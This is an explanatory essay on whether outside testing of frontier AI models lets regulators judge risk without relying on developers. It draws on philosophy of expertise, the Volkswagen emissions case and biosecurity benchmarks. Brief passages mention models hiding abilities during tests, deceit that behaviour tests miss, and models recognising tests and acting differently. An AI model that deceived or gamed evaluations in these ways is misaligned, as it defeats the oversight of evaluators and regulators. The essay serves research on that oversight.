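# Does testing AI systems free outsiders from depending on the developers' expertise?

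## Why was testing expected to make outsiders less dependent on insiders?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, to inform a judgment about risk. The models are general-purpose systems of the kind behind chatbots and software agents. The risks are mostly severe, such as help with making biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, or models acting on their own in ways that people cannot easily supervise. Developers, the companies that train the models, test them before release. Outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, also test them. Some are private, like the American non-profit METR, and some are governmental, like the UK's AI Security Institute.

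Outside testing is now part of law and official guidance. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also provides for third-party evaluation. In September 2026, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges close to an employee's. They did so under public and political pressure, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

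The hope is that governments and the public can judge the dangers of AI from test results alone, without taking the developers' word for them. An official who could not explain one line of a developer's training code can still see whether the model broke into the test computer.

### Taking an expert's word

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig asked how people can rationally believe things they have no evidence for, which is most of what most people believe. If A has evidence for a claim, and B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, Hardwig holds that B may rationally believe the claim too. But B's reasons are about A rather than the claim, and the case for the claim gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence for it. A chain of people relying on each other in this way must end with someone who has the evidence.

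Epistemic dependence is having to accept a claim because someone better placed vouches for it, without being able to check the grounds. The person relying on the expert may not have carried out the inquiry, may lack the competence to do so (perhaps permanently), may be unable to weigh the expert's evidence, and may not even understand it. All four are probably true of a member of parliament who hears from a developer that a certain model could not help a novice make a pathogen.

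Hardwig grants that people can check one expert by consulting others, but says that in his own case he would have "only extended and refined this reliance". Similarly, if a third-party evaluator merely reports that the developer's tests look sound, the member of parliament has to rely on the evaluator as well as the developer.

The extra link may still be worth having, because Hardwig allows an exception. He thinks a layperson normally cannot rationally overrule an acknowledged expert, but may refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, argues in bad faith, or gives way to pressure from colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument and detect the bias. Developers plainly have a stake. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that a company faces a conflict of interest when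 it designs, runs or interprets tests of its own product, especially if governments use the results in regulation. Evaluators who depend on developers for business face one too. Outsiders therefore have reason not to take the developer's word, but have nothing of their own to replace it. People hoped that testing would provide a replacement.

Testing could not remove dependence altogether. Hardwig gives the example of a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Regulators can accept this kind of dependence, as particle physicists do. A more sensible aim for testing is to let outsiders rely on fewer people, and on people with no stake in the outcome.

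Dependence also comes in degrees, which the sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2002) named in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. They distinguish people with no expertise in a field from those with interactional expertise, who know enough to talk usefully with its practitioners, and those with contributory expertise, who know enough to add to the work. A reviewer of their later book in American Scientist (2008) defines contributory expertise as enough skill and tacit knowledge (the kind that nobody has written down) to take part fully in an activity. An engineer who trains AI models has contributory expertise. A civil servant who has spent years around such engineers, and can find the weak spot in a technical argument but could not train a model, has interactional expertise.

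Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that someone can learn enough through conversation alone to make technical judgments as well as a practitioner, though never enough to do the work. Collins himself is an example, having spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect such waves with instruments four kilometres long. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise enough and that the extra length would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running in the "power-recycled" configuration that the large instruments would need, and it had not. Barish agreed that some noise could depend on the configuration, but he considered this a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental obstacle.

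An outsider who can ask an AI developer the equivalent question (did you test the model in the form people will use?) is no longer a layperson in Hardwig's sense. Peer reviewers and managers of technical projects rely on the same ability, but it takes a long time to acquire. Collins had worked at it for nearly a decade before he passed for a gravitational-wave physicist in a written test, and that test excluded mathematical questions. He also warns that a clear account of a science makes readers feel they understand it when they do not, so a well-written safety report may reassure people who have not understood it.

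### Measuring what comes out

Regulators of food, chemicals and air pollution met the same difficulty long before AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three ways a government can intervene: it can prescribe the technology a firm uses, set a result the firm must reach, or make the firm plan how to manage the hazard. They assume that firms generally know better than governments how to get a given result, which makes regulating the result attractive. A factory's engineers may understand the furnace far better than any inspector does, but the inspector needs only a monitor in the smokestack to check the emissions. The government benefits from the firm's knowledge without having to possess or trust it.

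Rules of this kind also leave room for new technology, according to *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), which summarises a workshop of American officials and researchers. The participants admitted that they had little empirical evidence on how well such rules work. The rules depend on the regulator being able to measure the result. American meat inspectors long relied on the look and smell of carcasses, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring processors to analyse their own hazards and write their own control plans. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for such mandatory planning is strongest where a government cannot measure the result and the firms differ too much for one prescribed technology to suit them all. In those cases the regulator again relies on the firm's knowledge.

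Testing a system's results is even more attractive with AI models, because their makers cannot judge the mechanism very well either. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve, and nobody decides what the individual numbers do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers grow such systems more than they build them and cannot say precisely why a model chooses one word over another. Researchers at his company had by then found over 30 million "features", internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Even developers often find it hard to predict how models will acquire new capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts from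 many countries.

Chemical engineers know things about their reactions that a factory inspector does not. But if AI developers find out what a model can do largely by trying it, an outsider with the same model and a good test might learn about as much as they do. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor warns against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand how it works inside. For most technologies, reliable performance under real conditions is what counts.

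However, as came up at the 2002 workshop, inspectors can measure smoke, but someone has to predict a reactor meltdown before it happens, usually with a computer simulation. The more complicated the analysis, the fewer people can follow it, and governments then turn to outside experts or accept the regulated firm's analysis too readily. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion" among firms that interpret their own simulations. An AI evaluation measures how a model performs on a task today, but the harm that worries people lies in the future and outside the test. In that respect, evaluating AI is more like predicting a meltdown than measuring smoke. Benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk, a shortfall that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

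### From question to verdict

This example illustrates the steps, using methods from the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help an inexperienced criminal break into a company's network.

Testing has to begin with a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where the AI model would help. A government institute is well placed to write it, because details about criminals and their methods can be highly sensitive. The developer has usually named a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it says stronger safeguards become necessary. The Institute has also worked on its own thresholds, and aims to define in advance which test results would cross them.

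An evaluator, either the Institute or a private third party, cannot let the model attack a real company, so it builds a proxy task, which is a safe and measurable substitute for the dangerous one. The Institute often uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the evaluator hides a string of text (the flag) in a target computer system and the model has to find it. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or does not.

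The developer now supplies the model and usually lets the evaluator only send inputs and read outputs, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The evaluator puts the model in a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and tries different prompts and settings to draw out its full ability. Evaluators call this elicitation. The evaluator also needs a baseline that shows how well people with the relevant skill do on the same tasks, in how much time, and with or without the internet.

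If the model captures 14 flags out of 40 and novices with a search engine capture 10 (imaginary figures), the evaluator still has to decide what that result implies about real networks. The AI Security Institute cautions that performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area does not establish that the model is weak in the others. The developer then decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The reader of the report, perhaps a minister or a journalist, may see only a few sentences in the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model, which often omits details of the method. That reader is still in the position of Hardwig's B, but now relies on the evaluator as well as the developer. The Institute itself thinks the science is too new for independent tests to certify that a system is safe.

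In real evaluations, teams can divide the work further. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise on AI agents that several countries' institutes held in 2025. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis, and the published record does not mention Kenya running a model. Writing the tasks therefore did not give the Kenyan team control over the evaluation. The paper calls an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence, and can repeat the tests and keep testing over time.

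### What the argument takes for granted

Set out as premises, the case for testing as a way around the insiders looks like this:

1. If a model is dangerous, the danger shows in its behaviour.
2. A test can provoke that behaviour.
3. An outsider can read the result.
4. So an outsider can judge the danger without the insiders' knowledge.

The argument is strongest when a test provokes something alarming. If the model finds the flag, the evaluator can be sure it has that ability without a theory of neural networks, and can show the log to a sceptic. Even so, each premise of the argument still requires someone to make a judgment.

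The first premise ignores the need to choose which dangers to test for. A model can behave in endless ways, and evaluators test only for behaviour they have some reason to worry about. A capture-the-flag test, for example, doesn't measure dangers involving pathogens. The premise may also be false for some dangers, such as deceit. Amodei, whose company runs behavioural tests, considers outward behaviour unreliable evidence in this case because deceit is what the testers are looking for. He compares testing for it this way to asking people whether they are terrorists.

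For the second premise, someone has to judge the test itself, including whether finding a flag is enough like breaking into a company and whether the evaluator tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. The AI Security Institute admits that it is a long way from being able to claim that it gets close to the most a well-motivated user might get out of a model. Thurnherr and colleagues note that researchers have prompted or trained models to hide specific abilities during tests.

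On the third point, anyone can read "14 out of 40", but interpreting it as a level of risk requires a baseline, a threshold and often a grader. Open-ended answers about chemistry contain no flag to check for, so the Institute has language models mark them against rubrics written by human experts, and calibrates the marks against human experts' scores. A stricter rubric would give the same answers a lower score. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that interpreting results accurately can require extensive knowledge of how a test's developers built it, which outsiders reading the report seldom have.

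These judgments require three kinds of knowledge that the phrase "AI expertise" tends to conflate. Knowledge of the hazard covers how people make pathogens or break into networks, and what usually stops them. Knowledge of the model covers how the developer trained it, what safeguards it has, and which prompts and tools make it perform best. Knowledge of measurement covers task design, the choice of a comparison group, grading and statistical uncertainty. Choosing a danger requires, above all, knowledge of the hazard. Judging whether a test has provoked the behaviour requires knowledge of the model, and enough knowledge of the hazard to confirm that the proxy is sound. Interpreting a score mainly requires knowledge of measurement, but using a threshold also requires knowledge of the hazard.

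Developers' inside knowledge is mainly of the model. They do not learn virology by training a system on biology papers. They can hire virologists, but so can a government, and on some hazards a government starts ahead. The AI Security Institute counts the ability to use national-security information among the advantages of state testers. However, according to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), regulators can order evaluations but rarely have the subject knowledge needed to design the criteria. People without formal qualifications may have that knowledge. Collins and Evans discuss the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, whose hills received radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, which bore directly on how to limit the contamination. In some respects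 their expertise exceeded that of the scientists.

Expertise in measurement isn't exclusive to developers either; statisticians and designers of clinical trials have practised it for generations. In practice, however, only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous outside evaluations, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and Thurnherr and colleagues find that much of the expertise and data for building evaluations is in the private sector. A rich developer can gather all three kinds of know-how, but it has a privileged position only with regard to its own model.

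The dependence Hardwig described has several parts, and in some of them the insider depends on the outsider. When a virologist marks a model's answer about growing a virus, the virologist is the expert and the engineer who trained the model is the layperson. An outside evaluator may have only interactional expertise about the model itself, enough to ask Collins's question about the configuration. How much this matters depends on the claim. Evaluators need almost nothing from the developers to establish that a released model can capture a certain flag. But to establish that no user will ever get more out of the model than they did in testing, they would want to know much of what the developers know, and perhaps some things the developers haven't found out.

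## What do tests of other technologies show about the expertise that testing needs?

Long before AI testing, scientists and engineers sometimes agreed on what an instrument had recorded but disagreed about what it meant. In some cases they doubted that the experimenter had done the test properly. In others, everyone accepted that the test had been done properly, but some doubted that it resembled real conditions closely enough.

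### The experimenter's regress

In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples that general relativity predicts. His detector was a large aluminium bar, hung in a vacuum and shielded from vibration, with crystals that turned tremors into electrical signals. He reported about seven peaks a day, far more than cosmological theories allowed. Six other experiments found nothing, but they did not settle the dispute. Weber criticised all six, and his own critics found fault with five of them, according to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of slides on Collins's study of the dispute.

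Collins used the episode in *Changing Order* (1985) to describe what he calls the experimenter's regress. The right result for a detector depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. To find that out, a physicist has to build a good detector and look. But to know whether her detector is good, she has to check that it gives the right result, which she can't do without already knowing whether the waves are there.

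Most experiments avoid this circularity because people already know what success looks like. A laser, for example, either produces a beam or does not. When nobody knows what success looks like, checking the method is of limited help. Experimenting is a skill that depends on tacit knowledge, as Collins (2016) explains in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, so the only reliable way to tell whether someone has done it properly is to look at the result.

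The physicists Collins interviewed judged each other partly by honesty, reputation, laboratory size and even nationality. Then one of them, whom Collins calls Q, published a forceful attack meant to end the argument over Weber. A member of Q's group thought that an ordinary paper reporting no waves "would have just sunk without trace". By 1975 most physicists had concluded that Weber was wrong. Collins holds that evidence and argument alone did not force this conclusion, and that the regress stops when a community agrees to limit which interpretations it will take seriously.

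Critics reply that physicists had better reasons than that. In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), the philosopher Allan Franklin argues against Collins and stresses calibration, which means feeding an instrument a signal one already understands. Perovic (2017) reports in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* that Franklin considers this a reasonable way to validate results independently of how anyone interprets them. Some of Weber's critics had calibrated their detectors by sending electrostatic pulses into the bars. They persuaded Weber to do the same, and found that their detectors seemed at least as sensitive as his. Zuppone also maintains, in a doctoral thesis, that scientific grounds can settle such controversies. Feiten points out a gap in Collins's inference, since physicists may have relied on reputation even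 though scientific criteria were available.

Collins answers that calibration works only if the artificial pulse affects the bar as a gravitational wave would. One researcher objected that a pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on all of it. Franklin's position seems stronger here, since anyone who rejects the pulses should explain why a wave would act so differently. But even on Franklin's view, someone has to judge that the pulse and the wave are similar enough, and a spectator with only the printouts could not have done that, because it requires knowledge of physics.

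### Is the test enough like real use?

This kind of judgment is central to the sociologist Trevor Pinch's account of how people test technology. An engineer tests a machine to learn how it will behave in use, and so has to assume that the test is similar to use in the ways that matter. The two always differ in some way, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore, and anyone who dislikes the result can point to a difference and say that it matters.

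Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, describes disputes of this kind over nuclear missile guidance in *Inventing Accuracy*. The United States launches its intercontinental missiles only from Vandenberg in California, as Bowlus notes in *How Vandenberg Became a One Stop Shop for Peace Activists*. Test missiles fly west over the Pacific. In a war with the Soviet Union, missiles would have flown north over the Arctic, through a slightly different gravitational field and into different weather. Crews also prepare a test missile with more care than one that has sat in a silo for years. Critics worried especially about what they called bias, meaning that warheads might land in a tight cluster, as they did in tests, but centred some way from the target.

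The people who made these objections had quite different politics. Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate and a supporter of crewed bombers, campaigned on his doubts about missiles, according to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post on MacKenzie's work. Andrew and Alexander Cockburn raised the problem of bias from the other side in a 1980 article for The New York Review of Books, complaining that belief in missile accuracy had led to an expensive new missile, the MX, and weakened the case for an arms-control treaty. According to Bunn and Tsipis, after the Soviet Union began testing a better guidance system in 1977, American planners feared that Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to destroy most American missiles in the ground. Guidance engineers replied to the critics that they had measured the Earth's gravity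 and could correct for it, but nobody could settle the argument by firing the missiles at their real targets.

MacKenzie also noticed that the people with the fewest doubts about the measurements were those who supported the missile programme and used its figures but had no hand in producing them. The engineers closest to the measurements had some doubts, and people committed to a rival weapon had many. He called the dip in doubt among the programme's supporters the "certainty trough". If he is right, a politician who asks a programme's managers how good a test was will probably get a more confident answer than its engineers would give.

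Jet engines are easier to test, and regulators make manufacturers fire dead birds into them. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes the tests a new engine must pass to be certified by the US Federal Aviation Administration. While running at full climbing speed, the engine must survive a four-pound bird (eight pounds for very large engines) without catching fire or throwing blade fragments through its casing. It must also withstand a volley of eight medium birds and another of sixteen small ones without losing more than a quarter of its power.

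Experts inside and outside the industry dispute whether tests that fire birds into jet engines resemble what happens near an airport. The regulator specifies the weight of the birds but not the species, and testers often use chickens, which are cheap but almost never get sucked into engines in real flights. After an engine swallowed a cormorant in 2004, American Airlines explained the damage by saying that cormorants are meatier and bonier than other birds. Critics also doubt that birds fired one after another behave like a flock, and the sixteen used may be too few: one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. The tests include no volley of large birds, although geese fly in flocks and brought a US Airways flight down in the Hudson River in January 2009. Deciding whether an engine has passed also takes judgment. For example, the regulator can order a retest if two birds hit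 the same blade and it considers that unrepresentative.

Downer doesn't conclude that flying is unsafe. Airliner engines routinely take in birds, and the industry's safety record is still excellent. In a later paper, Downer argues that calculating a new airframe's reliability cannot work in principle but does work in practice, for reasons peculiar to aviation. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and study failures closely, so much of the record of older airliners applies to a new one. Much of people's confidence in the tests therefore comes from decades of flying, and a technology that changes quickly has no such record.

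### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

The strongest case on the other side began as an attempt to show European lawmakers that low diesel emissions were feasible. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe gave off far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and respiratory disease, on the road than in official tests. It expected the American versions to be cleaner. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the ICCT gave West Virginia University about $69,000 to take measurements. The university's researchers did not set out to look for fraud.

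In spring 2013 the university's engineers drove three diesel cars around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco and sampled the exhaust with a portable analyser. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The legal limit was about 0.04 grams of NOx per kilometre.

| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the limit | NOx in the official laboratory test |
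|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times | 0.022 g/km |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times | 0.016 g/km |
| BMW | at or below the limit, but about 10 times on hills | not measured |

The Volkswagens easily passed the emissions test in the laboratory but failed badly on the road. The engineers had ruled out several innocent explanations. They had scanned all three cars for faults and found none. They had run the portable analyser alongside the instruments in California's certification laboratory to check that the readings agreed. Cold engines usually emit more NOx, but these engines were already warm during the road tests. One of the routes included part of the 1970s Los Angeles drive on which the official city test was based.

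This work required people who had spent their careers measuring diesel exhaust (what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise) and who knew enough about pollution controls to see that the readings were strange, but it didn't require a look at the engine software. The choice of routes mattered too. The Passat's emissions averaged six times the limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but they met the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control on, so a team that had tested only on those stretches would have missed the problem.

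The engineers could not establish why emissions were so high. Thompson and colleagues suggested that part of the Jetta's excess arose because the device that traps NOx probably filled up and overflowed while the soot filter was burning itself clean. They confined their conclusions to the three cars they tested. ICCT (2014) soon combined their data with measurements from Europe to cover 15 cars, but a gap between laboratory and road was not proof of cheating, since earlier European research had found cars exceeding the limits by an average of four to seven times. The gap was not proof of a crime either, because the law required cars to meet the limit over the laboratory cycle, and these cars did. To find an illegal "defeat device", regulators had to identify a feature that weakened the pollution controls in normal driving without an accepted justification, such as protecting the engine from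 damage. They therefore needed to know how Volkswagen had designed the car and why.

The BMW helped because it showed that a diesel car could do much better. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the ICCT as saying that the inconsistency between the cars was a major reason for contacting the regulators. The California Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then ran their own tests and put increasingly detailed questions to the company. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen later agreed with the US Department of Justice, its employees responded in October 2014 by blaming driving patterns and technical problems, in effect disputing the comparison between the laboratory and the road. They also offered repairs. An employee revealed, against instructions, that some cars treated their exhaust differently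 during tests, but only in August 2015, after the regulators had threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models. Volkswagen formally admitted this on 3 September, almost sixteen months after the university's report.

Volkswagen's admissions showed how the cheating worked and that it was deliberate. Its software recognised the official driving cycles, which regulators publish, and turned up the pollution controls during the test. A later version also checked whether the steering wheel was turning, because nobody steers a car on rollers. In 2006 a supervisor who knew about the software told staff, in effect, not to get caught. About 585,000 cars had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to a penalty of $2.8 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*.

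The company's larger, three-litre engines show how much depended on the choice of test. In January 2015 California refused to approve the 2016 models with those engines until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that the engines did not have the same problem. Audi's staff said in March that they did not, and the state approved the cars the next day. After the September admission, the board tried driving cycles that differed from the official ones. In a letter of 2 November, *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc. (VW)* (2015), it told the company that an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg behaved like the cars already known to cheat. Volkswagen denied this the same day, but Audi admitted it to the EPA seventeen days later. So regulators could find a hidden defeat device before the maker confessed to it, although they already knew what to look for from an earlier confession.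 The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency made such screening a regular part of its oversight, and Carder and colleagues proposed "surprise" test cycles.

### Why it worked

The university's engineers had several advantages over the critics of missile tests. Everyone, including Volkswagen, agreed on what a gram of NOx was, and 0.5 grams per kilometre was obviously over the legal limit. Anyone can buy or borrow a car, so the engineers needed no permission from the company and could drive it wherever its customers did. Their analyser came from an instrument maker, and they had checked it in a government laboratory. Cars are made to be driven on roads, so there was much less room to argue about whether the test resembled real use than there is when a chicken is fired into an engine. The missile critics also had an agreed quantity, the distance from the target, but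 only the armed forces could launch a missile, and they kept much of the data secret.

The engineers also had an easier claim to support, because they needed to show only that some cars sometimes exceeded the limit by a wide margin. To show that a car would never do so on any road, they would have had to know what might cause it to. To learn the cause, they needed regulators who could keep the cars off the market until the company explained itself.

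These conditions hold only partly for AI models. Anyone can try a released model, and outsiders can write their own tasks and build their own harness, but before release they can test only what the developer gives them. There is no unit of danger as widely accepted as grams of NOx, and the closest thing to a limit is usually a capability threshold that the developer has set for itself. Evaluators can watch a model write code, much as the engineers watched cars on the road, but they cannot let it help with a real biological attack. They have to draw conclusions about that from a proxy task, as the missile engineers did from flights over the Pacific. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if nobody programmed it to.

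## Who knows enough to decide which dangers to test for?

American law had already named the pollutant and set the limit before the West Virginia engineers measured any exhaust. For AI, developers have so far made most of the decisions about which harms matter, who might cause them, and how much help from a model is too much.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions a danger must meet for the company to track it most closely. There must be a plausible route from the model's ability to the harm, and a way to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be harm that people could not already cause with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or beyond repair. In 2025, three areas met these conditions: biology and chemistry,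 cyber security, and AI that speeds up AI research.

Specialists can judge whether a route to harm is plausible, but their expertise doesn't settle whether the threshold should be thousands of deaths or hundreds. Members of the public have as good a claim to a view on that as engineers do. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders reviews and approves the threat models, with advice from outside experts and the US government where the company thinks it appropriate. The requirement that a danger be measurable is awkward, since a danger can be left off the main list simply because nobody has worked out how to test for it. OpenAI puts such dangers on a second list for further research.

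### From a harm to a score

For example, to test whether a model might help someone start an epidemic, an evaluator has to turn that question into tasks the model can attempt on a computer, roughly as follows.

| Step | In this case | Knowledge it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | A deliberate outbreak of a known disease | Hazard |
| Name the actor | Someone with basic scientific training and no experience with pathogens | Hazard |
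| List what now stops that actor | No laboratory, no materials, too little practical skill | Hazard |
| Write tasks that stand in for those obstacles | Questions about why a harmless laboratory procedure failed | Hazard and measurement |
| Get the model to do its best | A version that does not refuse, with suitable tools | Model |
| Choose the score that counts as alarming | As good as a typical scientist with a PhD | Measurement and hazard |

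Most of the later choices follow from the list of obstacles. In June 2025 OpenAI wrote that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier, though not an absolute one. A chatbot cannot provide a laboratory, so evaluators concentrate on obstacles that advice could remove, such as not knowing why an experiment went wrong. Biologists learn which of these obstacles actually stop people by watching beginners fail in the lab.

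The score that should cause alarm is the hardest part to justify. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing how well people do a task with and without the model, and dividing one score by the other. It gives a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect a study should be able to detect, but nothing in biology makes five the right number. Some tests have no threshold for alarm. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI said it did not yet have a threshold for concern.

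### How ProtocolQA came to matter

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the model's help is compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the threshold more briefly, as whether the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm.

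OpenAI tested GPT-5 with long written questions about each stage of making a biological weapon. It had designed the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national-security work. OpenAI also used four tests with scores from human experts.

| Test | What the model has to do | Experts' score | How the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Answer 350 questions about problems in virology experiments | 22.1% (median) | All scored higher |
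| ProtocolQA | Find the serious mistake in 108 common published procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | All scored lower |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on what practitioners know but rarely write down | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | All beat 63%, none beat 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Answer 156 questions on errors in scientists' own unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | GPT-5 came first, one point ahead of o3 |

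By then o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. METR noted this in its review of OpenAI's tests of another model, gpt-oss-120b, and concluded that performance on ProtocolQA seemed especially important to whether a model would count as High. So a judgment about biological weapons depended heavily on 108 questions and on the 19 scientists who had supplied the baseline. An earlier version of the test had also overestimated how well models did, and OpenAI had to fix it and rerun all the models.

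Only a biologist can judge how good a proxy ProtocolQA is. Each question describes a well-known procedure containing a glaring error, along with the laboratory result, and the model must say how to fix the error. A model that cannot do this would probably be a poor tutor for a beginner. But beginners also make subtler mistakes in unpublished procedures, and OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench to cover those.

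All four tests compare people who have PhDs with a model working alone, but the threshold is about what a beginner could do with the model's help. Using the results to judge whether a model meets the threshold requires assuming that its knowledge carries over to the person using it. Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to test people and models together for this reason, but they acknowledge that such studies can take months while new models arrive much faster.

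The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model did better than four-fifths of the experts but worse than the experts' consensus, so a company could truthfully report that its model had beaten the experts or that it hadn't.

OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High even though all its models had fallen short on ProtocolQA. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way and was taking a precaution. That was probably sensible, but it means no reader could have worked out the rating from the scores. METR had asked for clear criteria, and it reports that OpenAI first described a "holistic process" and later mentioned internal thresholds fixed in advance but did not share them. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still lists ProtocolQA among the biology tests.

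### When a low score is reassuring

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute identify three main assumptions that must hold for results like these to show that an existing model is safe. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. Their proxy tasks must be a good measure of the dangerous tasks they stand in for. The evaluators must also have drawn out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation.

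Their point about proxies is that, logically, a model's failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if being able to do that task is necessary for causing the harm. Suppose parents want to know whether their teenage son could take the car to the next town without permission. They can relax if he can't start the engine, but they learn very little if he can't parallel park, because he could still drive there. Similarly, a low ProtocolQA score shows that a model can't help a novice only if spotting such errors is a necessary step. If the novice could get round that step, perhaps with help from someone more skilled, the low score proves much less.

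Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify their assumptions when the threat is human criminals. Evaluators would need to understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do, which is hard when the attacker might be a state. When an AI system causes harm on its own initiative, Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify the assumptions. The system might find a way to cause harm that no human has considered, and it might not need the skills that the proxy task tests.

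Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking proxies by experiment. Researchers would map tasks by similarity, then test whether performance on the proxy predicts performance on other safe tasks nearby. As an example, they propose that a proxy should pass if it accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in scores on tasks outside the original data. This would expose bad proxies, and it is better than relying on a hunch. But a quarter is not much, and nobody can test whether performance on the safe tasks predicts performance on the real attack, so someone still has to judge that the two are similar enough.

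Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and that outside experts review the justifications. Regulators could then stop development if the tests reveal too much danger, or if the justifications are missing or inadequate. Outsiders would be able to dispute specific assumptions, which is more useful than arguing about a score. For example, a microbiologist who has never seen the developer's code can dispute the statement "nobody could do this without being able to troubleshoot that procedure", and may well know more about it than the company does.

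According to the proposal, developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to halt a good deal of work at once. A regulator unwilling to do that might start accepting weak justifications, and the exercise would become a formality.

### Warnings from imperfect tests

Developers can reply that an imperfect proxy can still raise an alarm, as long as the proxy ability appears around the same time as the dangerous one, or preferably earlier. If last year's model could not find any flaws in a web browser and this year's finds several, people should pay attention, whether or not any particular attack requires that skill. Barnett and Thiergart partly agree. They think evaluations provide useful information and should probably go ahead even where nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, as long as developers do not use the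 results to argue that a model is safe.

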